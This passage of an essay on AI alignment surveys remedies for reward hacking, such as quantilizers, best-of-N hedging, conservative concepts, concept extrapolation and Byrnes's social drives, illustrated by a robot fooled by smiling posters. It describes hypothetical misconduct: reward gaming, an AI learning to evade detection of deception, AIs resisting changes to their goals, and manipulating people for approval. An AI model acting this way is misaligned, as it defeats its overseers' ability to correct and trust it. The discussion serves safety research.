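A quantilizer might also build or become a maximiser. According to *Embedded Agency*, it has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or designs a successor. MIRI replies that handing over to a maximiser would be bizarre, so it would rarely come up among the ordinary options. If one in a million of those options were a handover, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would hand over at most once in 10,000 choices.

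Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks in which the reward differed from the real aim. In one, a hopping robot had to travel forward, but its reward depended on how far it leaned. An agent trained to maximise this reward leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers, which learned from human demonstrations, achieved the real aim better than the maximisers in all three tasks. On the hopping task, one quantilizer also clearly beat an agent that ignored the reward and simply imitated the demonstrations. But quantilizers did somewhat worse than this imitator on the other two tasks, driving a car out of a valley and playing pinball.

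The theory's guarantee also requires a limit on how much better an option can be than its score suggests, and a smile detector may not meet that requirement. A crying child who needs company scores close to 0, so a robot that picks from the top 1% of smiles would almost never go to that child, though an ordinary guest would.

Quantilizers do have one advantage over the robot that subtracted a penalty for rare smiles. That robot still chose the one option it scored highest, and Carey shows that if the score is badly wrong about that option, there may be no limit on the loss. A quantilizer spreads its choices over many options, so an error in the score of any one option matters less.

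Language models often use a similar but simpler method called best-of-$N$. The model writes $N$ answers and keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. This makes any particular answer at most $N$ times as likely as it would be in a single try, so best-of-100 would choose our poster about 1% of the time, much like the quantilizer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that for a broad class of such methods, real quality inevitably rises and then falls as selection favors high scores more strongly. It recommends hedging, or relying less on the top score.

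*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tried this on models that control robots. As the number of candidates grew, picking the highest-scoring action increasingly favoured actions whose scores were too high. The researchers then had the system choose among 75 candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores. This helped only modestly, and no single setting was best on both measures for every type of scoring error.

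### Staying close to known examples

A quantilizer still selects some fakes because its detector gives them high scores. Conservative concepts are meant to change the detector so that it gives its highest scores to things close to real people.

Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, explains the idea with numbers. Suppose you know that 3, 5, 13 and 19 belong to a category and that 4, 14 and 28 don't. The simplest rule is "odd numbers", which also includes −1 and $9^{999}$. "Odd numbers from 3 to 19" fits just as well and includes only nine numbers, while "prime numbers from 3 to 19" includes seven. A list of the four known examples is narrower still, but it would exclude any new ones. A conservative learner looks for a fairly simple rule that includes as little as possible.

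This would help because the robot's makers can only label the fakes they think of. Arbital gives the example of an AI that makes burritos. If it learns the simplest rule separating good burritos from bad ones, its makers have to show it a burrito poisoned with botulinum toxin, another with ricin, and so on for every poison. A narrow rule based on the good burritos could exclude all of these at once, because none of the good examples contained any poison. A narrow rule based on real smiles could similarly exclude dolls, masks and posters that nobody had labelled.

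Taylor and colleagues point out that an AI making screwdrivers might reject every one it produces because none is quite the same shade as any of the examples. This matters less for the household robot, which only has to recognise people. But with too narrow a rule, it could still fail to recognise a baby born next year or anyone with an unusual face.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies a related idea to best-of-$N$. It lowers each answer's score according to how uncertain that score is:

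$$\text{cautious score} = \hat r - \lambda\,\alpha$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward model's score, $\alpha$ is the uncertainty and $\lambda$ is the weight given to that uncertainty. Suppose a real smile scores 0.90 with an uncertainty of 0.02, and the exaggerated poster scores 0.98 with an uncertainty of 0.30. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the smile gets 0.89 and the poster 0.83, so the robot stays with the family.

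This works only if $\alpha$ is small for typical inputs and large for strange ones. The AI-generated pictures that Xu and colleagues studied outscored real photographs without looking strange. If their uncertainty were also small, caution would not stop them from outscoring real photographs.

Arbital warns more generally that a powerful AI optimizing for a high score will search the whole region that counts as conservative, and even a narrow region may contain something harmful. The AI could flag unusual steps in its plans and ask a person to approve them, but then the person has to spot what is wrong. A rule about images also can't exclude a poisoned burrito that looks exactly like a good one. Arbital concludes that the boundary should go around the causes of what the AI senses, not around the images.

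### Rewarding the person behind the smile

Another approach is to reward the robot for a person's happiness instead of the look of a smile, so its reward no longer depends on detected features.

John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) explains why such a reward is hard to design. People value things they can only infer, which Wentworth calls latent variables. For example, a happy smile and a rigid grimace can look the same, but people care which one it is. They also care about the happiness of people they will never meet. Above all, they want others to actually be happy, not just look happy.

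Asking people for more feedback may not help. In Wentworth's example, you rank pictures of possible worlds for an AI. You give low ranks to worlds where the news shows mass graves, but you don't notice killings that no picture shows. The AI may conclude that you want mass killings kept out of the news.

The AI needs to connect its reward to whatever a person's idea of happiness refers to in the world, and that thing may not exist. For example, someone might value the happiness of ghosts. The AI will make bad predictions if it uses that person's model of the world, but a more accurate model may contain nothing that corresponds to a ghost.

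This problem seems less serious for people than for ghosts. Wentworth thinks that even a very different mind would pick out trees as a pattern, because examining one tree helps to predict others. A household robot would presumably pick out people for the same reason. It is less clear that the robot would divide up their feelings as we do.

Taylor and colleagues sketch one way to build such a reward. The makers arrange a situation $G$ that they know is good, such as a family member smiling at the robot. They then reward the robot for keeping the world similar to $G$:

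$$U(S) = -\lVert \phi(S) - \phi(G) \rVert^2$$

$S$ is the current state of the world as the robot understands it, and $\phi$ is a short description of that state. The researchers suggest choosing a $\phi$ that helps predict what the robot would observe after various actions. For example, a poster and a person may look alike from one angle but different once the robot moves its camera.

For example, suppose $\phi$ contains the size of the smile, whether the face looks solid from several angles, and whether it answers when the robot speaks.

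| What is in front of the robot | Smile | Solid | Answers | $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Family member smiling as in $G$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Tired family member | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | −0.36 |
| Ordinary poster | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| Exaggerated poster | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | −2.25 |
| Talking doll with an exaggerated smile | 1.5 | 1 | 1 | −0.25 |

Exaggeration now lowers the score, because a smile bigger than the one in $G$ counts as a difference. Nothing can score higher than the family member in $G$. But the talking doll still scores higher than the tired family member, and a doll with a normal smile would tie for the top score. More measurements would distinguish this doll from a person, but they might not distinguish a more realistic doll.

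A robot could also enter a virtual world that gives it all the same observations as a real smiling family would. To rule this out, Taylor and colleagues suggest that $\phi$ should change only gradually. Just before entering the virtual world, the robot could still turn back and find the room empty, so $\phi$ must be far from $G$ at that point. If $\phi$ can't jump, it must still be far from $G$ just after the robot enters. They say the idea needs more theoretical and experimental work.

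### Asking which meaning was intended

Everyone the robot met in training was both a smiling face and a happy person, so it couldn't learn from training which of the two mattered. A poster can show a smiling face with no happy person there. Stuart Armstrong calls this kind of breakdown model splintering, which he defines in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) as what happens when the features or concepts behind a goal stop working, as when physicists gave up the idea of the ether. Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Extrapolation*, argue that aligning AI requires the ability to extend a concept safely from the setting where it was defined to a more general one.

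*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* (2022) describes HappyFaces, a test of this ability created by Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman's company, Aligned AI. Every image shows a face with a word written across it. In the labelled images, the word is always "HAPPY" on smiling faces and "SAD" on the others, so a program could succeed by reading either the faces or the words. A second set has no labels and includes smiling faces with "SAD" written on them and unsmiling faces with "HAPPY".

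The program has to work out both possible rules. It can then show a person one mismatched image and keep the rule that matches the person's classification. Aligned AI later reported that its method also worked when smiling faces came with a red bar and frowning faces with a blue one. That test is harder in one respect, because a coloured bar is much simpler than a facial expression and a network would normally learn it first.

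If the robot asked its makers whether a poster counted as a person and they said no, it could drop the rule that gives posters a high score. This would help correct a detector that gives its highest score to something other than a real person.

It might not need many questions. Suppose real smiles in the training pictures always came with 20 other features, such as warm skin or a moving chest, and the makers might or might not require each one. That allows $2^{20}$ possible rules, or about a million, but 20 questions would be enough to find the right one if each showed an image with just one feature missing, a different one each time.

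The hard part is thinking of the features. HappyFaces supplies the mismatched images, so the program can find the two rules by looking for ways to divide pictures it already has. The household robot may have no pictures of the fake that eventually fools it. A robot that searches for high scores would find new fakes itself, and it would have to ask about each one before its reward led it to pursue that fake.

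The person answering can make mistakes too. If the robot shows its makers a photograph of an extremely lifelike doll, they may say it is a happy person. Asking people about images can't correct the mistakes they make when looking at those images.

### When should corrections stop?

The makers could keep correcting the robot for as long as it runs. Byrnes thinks this creates a dilemma, which he describes in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). The brain-like AI he has in mind learns in two ways. It updates what it knows, as when you learn that the capital of Uganda is Kampala, and it updates what it wants, as when you try a new activity and enjoy it.

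If rewards keep changing what the AI wants, it will come to exploit mistakes in the reward, as the learning robot did. The makers could prevent this by stopping changes to its desires while letting it keep learning facts. But its desires depend on concepts that shift as it learns more about the world.

Suppose the robot's desires stop changing while the whole family still lives at home, and then the grandmother moves away and starts calling on a screen. The robot might ignore her because it learned that flat faces don't count, or it might treat every face on a screen as equal to a visit from her. Its training doesn't determine which. If its desires were still changing, it would learn the wrong answer from the camera score, because a recording of the grandmother smiles just as much as she does.

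Byrnes doubts that the makers could stop training the robot after it has learned the right desire but before it learns to exploit mistakes, because the wrong desire may come first. For example, he thinks an AI would probably learn not to get caught misleading people before it learned not to mislead them, since it observes their annoyance when they catch it. Similarly, the household robot would probably learn to want smiles on camera before it learned to want people to be happy.

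Byrnes also warns that a concept such as "human flourishing" seems more reliable to us than it would be for an AI. When people judge whether some strange future counts as flourishing, they consult their own feelings, so the answer is bound to seem right to them. An AI without those feelings could rely only on the associations it had learned.

One reader replied that Claude and similar models already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar situations, using moral intuitions from training. Byrnes had partly anticipated this, arguing that even weird science-fiction scenarios aren't really new to a model trained on the internet, which is full of such stories and people's reactions to them. On that reasoning, a robot built on a language model should cope with posters and video calls, which are also common in human writing. The disagreement is about things nobody has written about yet.

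In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes says both options seem unacceptable and that he keeps going back and forth between them. If he has to choose, he leans toward continuing to update, because people's desires also change throughout their lives.

### Copying human drives

Byrnes's own approach is to give the AI the drives that make people care about one another, starting with Sympathy Reward, the pleasure of believing that a friend is happy. The AI would get none of this reward from a poster, as long as it knew the poster was only paper.

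To build this, the programmers need to find where the AI represents other people's emotions. Byrnes leans toward letting the AI watch many videos of people until it forms concepts of emotions by itself, then looking inside it to find and label those concepts. If the programmers label the wrong concept, such as "looks happy", the reward will depend on appearances again.

The AI also has to apply its sympathy to the right beings, which Byrnes calls getting the right moral circle. A circle that is too large would include teddy bears, and one that is too small could leave the AI as indifferent to people as most people are to bacteria. Detectors for faces and voices give a starting point, but even in humans they don't determine where the circle ends. Some people care about flies and others don't, and someone might start caring about bees after reading a blog post.

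People tend to sympathise where it feels good, so an AI built like them might find reasons to sympathise with very cheerful fakes. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that an animated character has feelings, and the character seems 20 times as happy as any person. If the AI multiplies happiness by the chance that it is real, the character counts for 2 and a happy person for 1. Knowing that the character is probably fake wouldn't be enough to make the AI prefer the person.

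A system that made no mistakes about feelings could still exaggerate. Byrnes expects an AI with only Sympathy Reward to maximize pleasure, perhaps by strapping everyone to tables on heroin drips. Or it might replace people with "hedonium", hypothetical matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. Hedonium would exaggerate happiness as the poster's enormous grin exaggerates a smile, but the happiness would be real.

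This is why Byrnes wants to add Approval Reward, which comes from believing that people think well of you. In humans, it leads to pride in being honest and helpful, and to respect for what other people want. For example, most people wouldn't force a stranger onto a heroin drip, even if the stranger would find it pleasant. But an AI could pursue approval to extremes too, by brainwashing people into adoring it and then altering their brains so that they could adore it even more.

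Byrnes presents the plan as unfinished. He thinks the two drives might keep each other in check if neither is too strong, but he doesn't know what the right balance is. The plan removes the simplest reason for preferring a poster to a real person, since the reward no longer comes from the image. But the AI might still change real people, or replace them with beings that are happier or more admiring.

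### What would a machine mother respond to?

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has proposed that AI companies copy a human drive by giving their models maternal instincts. *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports a talk he gave on this in Las Vegas in August 2025. Hinton expects any smart AI to try to stay alive and gain control, so he thinks people will fail if they try to dominate it. He knows of only one case in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one, "a mother being controlled by her baby". He was still making the case for maternal instincts in a Canadian radio interview in February 2026.

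*AI's 'maternal instinct' reveals a narrow view of gender roles* (Boran, 2026) calls the proposal sexist and collects other criticisms. The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that human maternal behaviour depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher, would rather have "human-centred AI" that preserves people's dignity and agency.

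Thagard is right that nobody can simply copy the instinct into a computer, but a computer might get a similar result by other means. The small networks that Enquist and Arak trained had no hormones, and they still developed preferences like those of a female bird. A caring machine could still be possible, then, but someone would have to design a mechanism for it, and the term "maternal instincts" names the result without describing how to produce it.

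Such a mechanism would need some cue to tell the AI who its babies are. If the cue were large eyes and round cheeks, the AI would favour babies over adults, and might favour cute cartoon characters over both. If it cared for whatever was in its home, as reed warblers do, it would also care for the poster. An AI that learned who its babies were from the first beings it met could take the wrong ones for its own, as in Lotem's model. Its makers could give people a secret password, like the call that fairy-wren chicks learn in the egg, but anyone who stole it could pass as a baby.

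A human mother usually knows her child from birth, through many cues and years of shared experience, and that advantage would be hard to reproduce in an AI. An AI looking after eight billion people would never have met most of them. For many, it would have little more than text and pictures, which AI systems can now fake.

A reed warbler and a cuckoo chick also have the relationship Hinton describes. The chick is helpless without the warbler, but it controls how hard the warbler works by calling like a whole brood. A signal that lets a baby control its mother will also work for anything else that can produce it.

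Hinton says most AI mothers wouldn't want to get rid of their maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want people to die. Byrnes similarly expects advanced AIs to resist changes to what they want, at least by default. But this resistance would also preserve mistakes. If a machine mother had mistaken the posters for its babies, it would try to stop the family from taking the posters down.
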